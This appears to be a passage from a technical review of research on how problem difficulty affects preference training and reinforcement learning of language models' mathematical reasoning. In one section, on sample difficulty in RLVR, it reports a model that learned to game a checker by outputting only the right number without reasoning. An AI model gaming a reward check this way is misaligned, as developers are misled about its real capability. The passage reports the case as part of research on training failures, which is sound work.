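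Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, filtered more strictly, keeping only problems on which two or three of five sampled solutions were correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 76.1 to 83.2 on GSM8K in the best case, but some combinations of data and method were unstable. Trained with SimPO on solutions generated by a step-by-step reasoning prompt, the model reached 77.6 at its best but averaged only 53.0 over five passes. With DPO on the same kind of data, it averaged 74.5.

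Dokmeci and colleagues suggest that the rejected solutions in that dataset were so poor and repetitive that they hindered learning. If so, easy pairs caused harm, which is consistent with Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. However, Dokmeci and colleagues didn't test this explanation by replacing the rejected solutions, and the much smaller drop with DPO shows that the training method matters too.

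### Learning from the gap between two weak responses

In other experiments, training on pairs of responses that clearly differ in quality improved reasoning, even when neither response was very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the gap between two responses even if both are worse than what it would write itself.

In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with 3 headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred 3 headings to 2 raised the average to 81, until nearly every word was a heading. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the examples. This is useful if the direction is "more correct", but a model can also extrapolate from a simple cue such as the number of headings.

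They then used DPO to train Tülu 3 8B, after SFT, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 66.2 on GSM8K, to answers from the 0.5B model, which scores 39.2. Tülu's own score rose from 76.0 to 79.8. Training it to prefer the 3B Qwen model's answers to the 1.5B model's raised its GSM8K score to 83.4 and its MATH score from 31.2 to 42.6. These results roughly matched those from training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on GPT-4o and much larger models. The MATH gain is a poor example of learning from weak data, though, because the 3B Qwen model scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice Tülu's score before DPO.

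Geng and colleagues varied the quality gap by pairing seven sizes of Qwen model in all 21 combinations, always preferring the larger model's answer. Tülu's average score over 11 benchmarks rose with the gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale and then levelled off, so wide gaps did no harm. Tülu got worse when trained on the two datasets that preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or the 14B model. During this training, it became less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training taught Tülu to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

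They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the true rule, where 1 is perfect. The student improves with high probability if it trains for a suitable time, the problem has enough dimensions, and

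$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 N>0$$

where $N$ measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. In high dimensions $N$ is usually close to zero, because unrelated errors rarely line up.

As the student gets better, the useful first term of the formula shrinks in proportion to $1-\alpha_0^2$. $N$ shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2}$ if the angle between the errors stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2}/\alpha_0$, which is 0.75 for a student with about 80% accuracy and 0.14 for one with about 95%. With the same teachers, the ratio is about five times lower for the better student. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but the result gives a reason to test preference training on tasks that a model has nearly mastered.

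### Correct and incorrect solutions in a reasoning model

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a model that already reasons at length. They built four sets of preference pairs from another model's solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They then ran DPO on each set.

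The starting model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Training on any of the four preference sets raised that average, and even the set that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones helped slightly. The set that preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the highest average, 73.0%, and the set in which both solutions were incorrect gave the lowest, 71.9%. On science and engineering questions, the two sets with incorrect rejected solutions gave 57.3% and 57.1%, compared with 56.7% and 56.6% for the other two.

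Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Their training settings are reasons for caution about this conclusion. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-8}$, a twentieth of the rate at which SimPO damaged Llama-3, so none of the runs could change the model much. They also kept the best checkpoint from before the loss levelled off, which favours small gains and leaves out any later decline.

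In another experiment, they always took the rejected solutions from a weak 3-billion-parameter model and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. As the gap in capability widened, mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and code scores rose steadily. They suggest that Nemotron-8B had little left to gain in mathematics because it already scored 91.2 on MATH. If so, training in a domain the model had largely mastered did little for that domain but didn't harm it, and it improved performance in others.

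Pairs with a wide gap between their two solutions were also useful. A judge model rated the solutions on qualities such as whether each step followed from the last. A model trained on all 16,500 pairs scored about 60% on hard mathematics, and one trained on only the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in any one quality came within 0.65 points of that score.

### An experiment that could identify the cause

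Only Geng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues varied difficulty at all, and they varied the gap between responses rather than how often the model solved the problem. Their results give little reason to worry about easy pairs. No experiment tests easy prompts directly, so the losses on GSM8K are not evidence against them. The drop in Mistral-7B's GSM8K score after Selective DPO isn't a direct test either, because Gao and colleagues also removed hard arithmetic when they sorted the pairs.

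Xiao and colleagues trained models on each quarter of UltraFeedback, split by difficulty. A first step that takes little compute would be to run GSM8K and MATH on similar models. This would show whether training on easy chat prompts degrades reasoning more than training on hard ones.

A fuller experiment would start with one model and a large pool of checkable problems, and estimate the model's pass rate on each problem from at least 64 samples. Researchers would then build training sets of equal size from problems with pass rates of, say, 5–15%, 40–60% and 90–98%. Each pair would contain a correct and an incorrect solution, both generated by the model. Within each band, half the sets would use pairs of similar solutions and half would use pairs of very different ones, to separate the effect of prompt difficulty from that of pair difficulty. Matching the solutions' lengths would remove length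 as a possible cause of any differences in the results.

Each set would need runs at several learning rates, with and without the added supervised loss, and with several random seeds. At 80% accuracy, a single GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so one run per condition could miss a real difference of 2 or 3 points. The tests should include problems harder than the training data and measure pass@k as well as pass@1.

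If easy problems are the cause, only the models trained on the 90–98% band should score below the starting model, even when training has moved all the models equally far from the starting model. If models trained on all three bands lose accuracy together as the learning rate rises, the size of the updates is the more likely cause. If only the models trained on sets with similar solutions do badly, the problem is how researchers build the pairs.

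## Experiments with reinforcement learning on easy problems alone

Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone usually either barely changes the model's performance or improves it less than harder problems would have. Researchers have also seen performance drop, but only in a few runs. The results depend heavily on what counts as easy, which ranges from problems the model almost always gets right to puzzles that other models solve easily.

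### Training on saturated problems

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can still learn from problems it has nearly mastered. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, and sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The model got all 128 right on 2,455 problems and between 121 and 127 right on another 2,147. Ordinary training on those 2,147 problems raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 40.7%.

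The model wrote 16 answers to each problem during training. At a pass rate of 124 in 128, all 16 are right about 60% of the time, so most groups gave no training signal. Kim and colleagues also used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rare failures get less weight than in standard GRPO.

Saturation is only part of the explanation, because the model gained little from MATH in general. Training on the whole set gave 40.9%, and training on only the 2,898 unsaturated problems gave 41.7%. Training on 2,147 medium-difficulty problems from a harder dataset, the same number as in the saturated set, gave 44.0%.

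Their remedy, failure-prefix conditioning, makes a saturated problem harder by starting the model partway through one of its own mistakes:

1. For each saturated problem, take one of the model's rare wrong answers.
2. Cut it off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, which gives nine unfinished solutions.
3. Have the model complete each one several times, and measure how often it still reaches the right answer.
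4. Keep the unfinished solution for which this rate is closest to 50%, and add it to the problem to make a new prompt.
5. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on the new prompts.

Suppose a model almost always solves 17 × 24 but once wrote that 17 × 4 is 78. The new prompt contains the problem followed by "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78". In some completions the model adds these numbers and gets 418, while in others it corrects the mistake and gets 408. The completions therefore earn different rewards, so the model can learn from them. Because the mistake is part of the prompt, training never rewards the model for writing it.

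This raised the average score to 44.5%, about the same as the new medium-difficulty problems did. Cutting every wrong answer at half its length, without measuring anything, raised it to 44.3%. Training longer didn't improve the score further, but collecting new mistakes from the trained model and repeating the process raised it to 45.0%.

Training made the model better at recovering from mistakes. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. However, the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 before training. The model apparently became more likely to abandon any line of reasoning, including a good one. The experiment tested only one small model, and only on mathematics, so it's unclear whether the method would help much larger models that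 already solve most available problems.

### What "collapse" means on MATH

In Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, the description of saturated data is more alarming. They argue that once a model solves most of its training problems, GRPO's signal vanishes and the model falls into "mode collapse", repeating a few safe kinds of solution. They trained two Qwen3 models on MATH and compared GRPO with their own method, Mixed-CUTS. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent:

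| | MATH, one attempt | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.5 | 21.5 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 86.4 | 26.6 | 57.9 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 90.8 | 41.7 | 71.9 |

GRPO improved the larger model on every measure in the table. The model solved more problems within 16 attempts on all five benchmarks that Liang and colleagues used, whereas a model that had collapsed onto a few kinds of solution should solve fewer. Their smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved on four of the five and slipped from 80.3 to 80.1 on the other. The randomness of the larger model's word choices stayed roughly level during training instead of falling. What they call collapse is a plateau in the larger model's AIME 2025 score, which levelled off under ordinary GRPO but kept rising under Mixed-CUTS, so ordinary GRPO missed a gain of 15 points.

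MATH was also less saturated than the argument implies. Kim and colleagues' model had almost the same average accuracy on the MATH training problems, 82.6%, but 39% of the problems fell below their cut-off for saturation. If Qwen3-4B was similar, it still gave both right and wrong answers to many of its training problems.

A difference between the models may explain why Kim and colleagues' model gained so little from the same dataset. Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode that scores 42.1% on AIME 2025 without further training. They trained the model with this mode switched off, so reinforcement learning may have brought out reasoning skills that it already had.

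Mixed-CUTS restores the training signal by making some answers less reliable. The model writes half of the answers in each group normally. For the other half, after a normal opening, it picks each next token with equal probability from the few most likely candidates, so these answers are wrong more often. If one answer in a group of eight is wrong, the variance of the rewards is 0.109 instead of zero. Liang and colleagues also write that the method provides a signal when all the answers are correct, but that can't happen with a right-or-wrong reward, and their own formula then gives a variance of zero.

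### Easy, medium and hard problems compared

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training on separate parts of MATH. A problem counts as easy if the model gets all eight sampled answers right, hard if it gets none right, and medium otherwise. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| | Before | Easy | Medium | Hard | All of MATH |
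|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 | 20.8 |

Training on easy problems improved both Qwen models. The larger one gained about two thirds as much as it did from the whole dataset, and the smaller one about 40% as much. The DeepSeek model's average fell by half a point, but this is not evidence of harm, because it got one fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 questions right, which alone lowers the average by 0.7 points. Repeated runs can also differ by more than half a point. A second set of results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of MATH averages 36.7 instead of 37.6.

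The easy and medium problems are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. In one place the paper defines medium problems as all those with at least one correct answer in eight, which would include the easy ones.

Training on hard problems gave every model its worst result and left two of the three below their starting scores. To find out why, the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on one problem at a time. With each of ten easy problems, its average across the five benchmarks ended between 33.4% and 36.2%, above the 31.1% from before training. With each of ten hard problems, the average ended between 26.0% and 39.8%.

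Training on the three hard problems that the model never learned to solve barely changed it. The worst damage came from problems where it found a shortcut. On one geometry problem, the checker rewarded a response that contained the right number and no reasoning. Over 58 training steps, the average length of the model's responses fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on 500 MATH test problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. This is less likely with easy problems because the model usually gets its reward by solving them properly.

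Training on one easy problem helped about as much as training on the whole easy subset. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from something other than learning new mathematics, possibly from general habits such as giving the final answer in the format the checker accepts. In the model's internal activity, training on easy problems strengthened recurring patterns linked to direct calculation and weakened those linked to deliberation. Responses also got shorter. These changes could hurt performance on harder questions, although average accuracy still rose for both Qwen models.

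### Easy problems from a competition scale

The title of *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) overstates its results, because the method, EasyRL, also trains on harder problems. EasyRL starts with GRPO on 2,000 problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale for competition mathematics. The model then writes its own answers to some of 18,000 harder problems. If two attempts agree, that answer becomes the target for further training, and if they disagree, the model may reconsider and choose an answer. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.6% on five mathematics tests, slightly more than the 49.5% from ordinary GRPO on all 20,000 problems with correct answers supplied.

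The comparison runs that stop after the 2,000 easy problems say more about easy data. Here are the average mathematics scores, in percent:

| | Before | GRPO on easy problems | EasyRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.5 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.4 | 23.6 | 24.9 |

Training on easy problems alone gave the two Qwen models about 45% of the gain from the full labeled dataset, with a tenth of the problems. Llama's gain of 2.2 points is much weaker evidence because it comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2024 and two more on a set of 40 AMC questions, while the model's scores on MATH and Minerva fell slightly.

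A higher score does not always mean better reasoning, because some of the gain can come from better formatting. Training on easy mathematics problems raised the smallest model's average on multiple-choice science questions from 1.5% to 7.9%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training would help to correct this, because the reward included a penalty for leaving out the box around the final answer.

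### Where easy problems did harm

In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) found a drawback that pass@1 would not show. They sampled 12 answers to each MATH problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and classed problems with 9 to 11 correct answers as easy, those with 5 to 8 as medium, and those with 1 to 4 as hard. They then trained the model separately on 1,400 problems of each kind, using groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers per problem, for nine runs in all.

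Larger groups slightly raised average accuracy at every level of difficulty. But as group size increased, pass@256 fell for models trained on easy problems, rose for those trained on hard problems, and peaked at groups of eight for those trained on medium problems. Yu, Jang and Yu suggest that the models trained on easy problems over-learn a few templates, which makes them more reliable on familiar questions but unable to solve others.

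The runs also differed in length. Every batch contained 256 answers, so it covered 16 problems with groups of 16 and 64 problems with groups of four. Five passes through the data therefore took about 440 updates with groups of 16, compared with 110 with groups of four. The longer training, rather than the extra answers per problem, could have caused the fall. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same increase raised pass@256 after training on hard problems. The comparison is also only between trained models, so it doesn't show whether any of them scored below the original model.

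Their mathematical explanation starts from the fact that, for a given average pass rate, pass@k is highest when all test problems have the same pass rate. They approximate the loss from uneven pass rates as

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,(1-\mu)^{k-2}\,\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average pass rate and $\sigma^2$ is its variance across problems. This is a poor approximation for large $k$. With $k=256$ and $\mu=0.3$, it gives a loss of less than $10^{-30}$, however uneven the pass rates are. In reality, if the model can never solve a tenth of the problems, pass@256 can't exceed 0.9. A fall in pass@256 therefore depends mainly on how many problems drop to a pass rate well below 1 in 256.

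Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, observed a fall in ordinary accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B on small sets of computer-generated puzzles about counting numbers, analysing graphs and tracking objects on a grid. A typical counting puzzle asks how many even numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3. The test puzzles covered all levels of difficulty, and the table shows accuracy in percent after training on easy ones only:

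| Easy training puzzles | Counting | Graphs | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| 100 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 49.9 |
| 200 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 56.7 |
| 500 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 53.1 |

Only one of the nine runs did worse than the untrained model. In that run, the score on held-out puzzles peaked at 0.89 halfway through training and then fell to 0.59, while some updates grew to more than 850 times their usual size. The small number of puzzles can't be the only cause, because a run with 100 puzzles of mixed difficulty remained stable and reached 44.2%. The poor result could still be bad luck, since Bauer and colleagues ran each condition once.

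The reward may have contributed. It scored format as well as correctness and took off points for answers with more than five reasoning steps, so training could keep pushing the model towards short answers after it had learned the easy puzzles. The hardest counting puzzles need up to seven steps.

Performance on harder puzzles depended on the type of puzzle. Bauer and colleagues report that models trained on easy counting puzzles did poorly on harder ones, although larger training sets helped. Models trained on easy graph puzzles also struggled with bigger graphs, partly because they often ran out of space before finishing an answer. Models trained on easy spatial puzzles did better. Of the 200 spatial test puzzles, 68 were easy, so the model that scored 56.7% must have solved at least a third of the harder ones.

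All of these puzzles counted as easy because ten models from several companies solved each one in at least two thirds of their combined attempts. Many may still have been difficult for Qwen3-4B, so the failed run is weak evidence about training on problems that a model has already mastered.

### Preferences between correct answers

Saturated problems can also provide preference pairs if one correct answer is better than another. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered correctly in all eight samples and ranked the answers by quality. They then trained the model either with DPO on the best and worst answers or with a ranking loss on all eight. The ranking loss penalizes the model for giving a lower-ranked answer a higher probability per token than a higher-ranked one, and an SFT term raises the probability of the best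 answer.

The model scored 67.8% on GSM8K before training. Its scores after training on 2,302 saturated GSM8K questions depended on who or what ranked the answers:

| Ranking based on | DPO | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-billion-parameter model's judgement | 75.5 | 70.3 |
| How little uncertainty the model had while writing | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| The model's own judgement | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| Chance | 67.7 | 64.6 |

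The DPO runs come closest so far to directly testing preference training on prompts that a model has mastered, and they show no loss of reasoning. Even arbitrary preferences between two correct answers left accuracy almost unchanged, although such pairs are often similar enough to risk likelihood displacement. Good rankings improved the model considerably. The evidence comes from one small base model, and the test questions resembled the training questions.

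The ranking loss lowered accuracy by 12 points when the model judged its own answers. The model's rankings had a weak negative correlation (−0.2) with the larger model's. But random rankings also lowered accuracy by 3 points, so the bad judgements account for about 9 of the 12 points lost. Unlike DPO, the ranking loss doesn't compare the model with a frozen reference, which Hiss and colleagues think allowed the model to drift further. The model could still solve 92.6% of the questions within eight attempts, down from 93.3%, so it mainly became less reliable.

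Training only on shorter addition and subtraction problems that the model had already mastered improved its accuracy on longer ones. The model initially solved 10.6% of the longer test problems. Training with the ranking loss and rankings by uncertainty raised this to 22.4%. SFT on the model's own correct answers to the same shorter problems raised it to 14.6%, so copying correct work explains only part of the improvement.

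### True losses and missed gains

The table classifies each result by comparing the model before and after training on easy problems, where the experiment allows it.

| Study | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's reasoning | No change, so a missed gain |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Improvement, but a missed gain |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | Improvement, but a missed gain |
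| | DeepSeekMath 7B | No clear change |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | Improvement, but less than with ten times the data |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | Possible improvement |
| Yu, Jang and Yu | Qwen2.5 3B | Lower pass@256 with larger groups, but no comparison with the original model |
| Bauer and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | True loss in one run, improvement in eight |
| Hiss and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | True loss on GSM8K with the ranking loss and random or self-judged rankings, but not with DPO |

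None of the true losses came from ordinary GRPO with correctness as the only reward. Bauer and colleagues' failed run also rewarded brevity and format, and Hiss and colleagues' losses came from preferences between answers that were all correct. This fits the prediction that saturated problems do little harm unless the reward distinguishes between correct answers. Easy prompts could therefore be riskier in preference training than in RLVR, because preference training always ranks one answer above another.

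## Experiments that mix or order easy and hard problems

Developers rarely train on easy problems alone, so the effect of mixing them with hard ones matters more in practice. In most experiments, including easy problems slows the model's progress on the hardest problems but improves its first answers on standard tests. Leaving them out also has a drawback, because a model trained only on hard problems gradually forgets how to solve easy ones.

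### Adding easy problems to very hard ones

Qu and colleagues collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. They trained the model with GRPO on these problems alone, and on mixtures that added 256 problems with a pass rate of about 30% or 256 with a pass rate of about 60%. With the mixtures, the model's success on the hard problems within 32 attempts rose faster at first than with the hard problems alone, but then levelled off and ended lower. The problems with the 60% pass rate hindered the model more than those with the 30% pass rate.

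They also tried a mixture with about 1,000 easy problems. The table shows the results in percent, including those for a version with hints. HMMT, a Harvard–MIT tournament, is usually harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
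| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard, with hints, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

The hard set is part of the training data, so its scores measure how well the model learned problems it had practised. On new problems, easy data mostly helped. Adding 1,000 easy problems raised first-attempt accuracy on AIME by 12 points, though it lowered the share of HMMT problems solved within 16 attempts by almost 4 points. Every mixture still beat the untrained model on every measure, so the harm from easy data was a smaller improvement on hard problems.

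Some of that missed gain may come from dilution. If the runs were equally long, adding 1,000 easy problems left the hard ones with about a fifth of the training. Dilution alone should slow learning without stopping it, so the plateau suggests interference. But going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems lowered the first-attempt score on the hard set but not the score with 16 attempts, as expected if the model could still find the solutions but had trained on them less.

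In a smaller demonstration, Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem paired with one easy problem. They compared two easy problems that the model initially solved about equally often, only one of which resembled the hard problem in wording and subject. When trained with the unrelated easy problem, the model quickly mastered it, then took much longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the related problem's effect, describing it in one place as slightly speeding up learning and in another as requiring many more steps than training on the hard problem alone.

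### Hints from written solutions

Qu and colleagues' remedy, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a solution to each hard problem. They take a human-written solution and find the shortest opening from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. They add this opening to the prompt as a hint and tell the model to continue from it. The training set contains each hard problem twice, with and without the hint. The model trains only on what it writes, not on the hint.

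Adding 1,000 easy problems lowered the first-attempt score on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2% without hints, but only from 15.5% to 14.0% with them. Including each hard problem twice also gives the model more practice on it, but hardly enough to explain a sixfold difference in the scores after easy problems were added. The result fits ray interference, which depends on the model rarely succeeding at the harder task. Developers may therefore not need to remove easy problems if they can find another way to help the model start solving hard ones.

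What the model learned on problems with hints carried over to the same problems without hints partly because the model reworked the hints. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or refer to the hint, it did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them. Training the model to copy full written solutions through SFT cut its first-attempt accuracy on AIME from 48.1% to 33.9%.

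### Training on only the easy or only the hard problems

Slow progress on hard problems may also reflect what a model learned in pretraining. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that models rely too heavily on that early learning, so reinforcement learning mostly improves what they already do well. They first tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because they could control everything it had seen. In pretraining, the $i$-th most common digit appeared with probability proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, so the most common digit made up about 41% of the images and the rarest about 2.6%. This made common digits easy for the network and rare ones hard.

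The network was then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. Training mostly on common digits or on an equal mix of all ten lowered pass@k. Training mostly on rare digits raised pass@k at first, but pass@k later fell as the network got worse at common digits. Networks trained from random weights, without pretraining, had no such losses. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

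In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, easier problems produced larger gradients, so Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these problems dominate the updates in mixed training. The finding is partly circular because they sorted the problems by how often the model solved them after a full round of training. The "easy" group therefore includes both problems the model could already solve and problems it learned to solve during that round, some of which may have been hard for the original model.

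They also trained separate copies of the model for 512 steps on all the problems, only the easy ones or only the hard ones. These are the pass@128 scores, in percent:

| | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy problems left the model below its starting point on all three tests. This result is the most direct evidence so far that easy problems can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. However, each score comes from a single run, and the drop on MATH-500 is about nine problems.

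Training on hard problems roughly preserved the Qwen model's range, but it preserved less of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's. The Llama model's pass@128 on OlympiadBench fell from 61.0 to 57.8 after training on hard problems and to 50.4 after training on all problems. On MATH-500, it fell from 91.3 to 89.1 after training on hard problems and to 83.4 after training on all problems.

### Forgetting easy problems

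When Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues continued training the Qwen model on hard problems, from 512 to 2,048 steps, its overall pass@128 fell and its average accuracy on MATH-500 tended to fall. But pass@128 kept rising on test problems that the original model had never solved, so the drop in overall pass@128 came from problems the model used to solve. A test of only problems the model can't yet solve would therefore show progress from long training on hard problems, even though a general mathematics test could show a decline.

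Models can also forget easy problems during ordinary mixed training, because updates from other problems continue after a solved problem stops providing a training signal. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) rechecked problems that an 8-billion-parameter model for images and text had solved in every attempt. In 21% of 1,275 checks, the model got at least one attempt wrong. This figure is weak evidence of forgetting by itself, because with eight attempts per check, their usual setting, a problem with a steady pass rate of 0.97 would produce at least one error 22% of the time.

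Their controlled comparison is better evidence. From the same point in training, they brought back solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind one that reviewed the problems immediately.

Qin and colleagues then used about 2% of the training prompts to review solved problems, without increasing the number of answers the model sampled. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose to 64.1%, compared with 60.3% for plain GRPO. Using 4% or 10% for review brought no further gain. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) proposes a similar pool of solved problems to retest occasionally. Li sampled solved prompts less often in *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford student project, and pass@1 fell from 53.0% to 39.3%, although this was only one run with 50 test prompts.

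Repeated measurements of individual problems can exaggerate forgetting. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems during GRPO, sampling 32 answers per problem at each check. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. The pass rate changed direction at least once for 53% of the problems, with swings of at least 12.5 percentage points, but random variation between samples can easily produce swings of that size. Only 5% of the problems changed direction with swings of at least 25 points.

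Reinforcement learning may cause some forgetting through the order in which it produces training data. Even if a developer draws prompts at random, the problems that give a training signal change as the model improves. To test the effect of this order, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used SFT to train fresh copies of the starting model on them, in either original or shuffled order. They measured forgetting on each test problem as the gap between a model's best pass rate so far and its current one.

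For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the average gap was 7.9 points with the original order and 3.6 with the shuffled order. Pass@64 was 51.9 with the original order and 59.4 with the shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task, and lower pass@64 in five. When Shen and colleagues mixed earlier answers back into the ordered data, they recovered 7.2 of the 7.5 points of pass@64 lost on mathematics. The style of the answers also changed as the model that wrote them changed, so difficulty may explain only part of the effect.

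### What an easy-to-hard curriculum can achieve

An easy-to-hard curriculum is meant to get a model started on problems it can't yet solve. For example, practice on two-step problems may let the model solve a few three-step problems. Training on those can then help it solve longer ones, up to five-step problems that it always failed at first. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* proves that, in a simplified setting, a curriculum can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. The proof requires each stage to be easier for the starting model.

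In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) show how much easy problems can help when a model can't yet solve hard ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. When trained only on hard puzzles, the model scored zero at every level of difficulty. When trained on an equal mix of four levels, it solved more than 20% of the hard puzzles. On MATH, training on hard problems alone gave 38.2% accuracy on hard test problems, compared with 46.3% for the mix.

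They then tried changing the mix during training. In their most flexible schedule, the probability of drawing a problem of level $k$, from 0 for trivial to 3 for hard, is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2s^2}\right),\qquad x_t=3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^a$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps, $a$ controls how quickly training moves to harder problems, and $s$ controls how widely the schedule mixes difficulty levels. With $a=0.25$ and $s=0.75$, trivial problems make up only about 4% of the data after a tenth of training, and medium ones about half. With $a=0.75$ and $s=0.25$, the model is still training almost entirely on trivial and easy problems at that point.

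These are the results on hard test problems, in percent. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Equal mix throughout | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level at a time | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| $a=0.25$, $s=0.75$ | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| $a=0.5$, $s=0.5$ | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
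| $a=0.75$, $s=0.25$ | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |
| Gradual shift without settings to tune | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |

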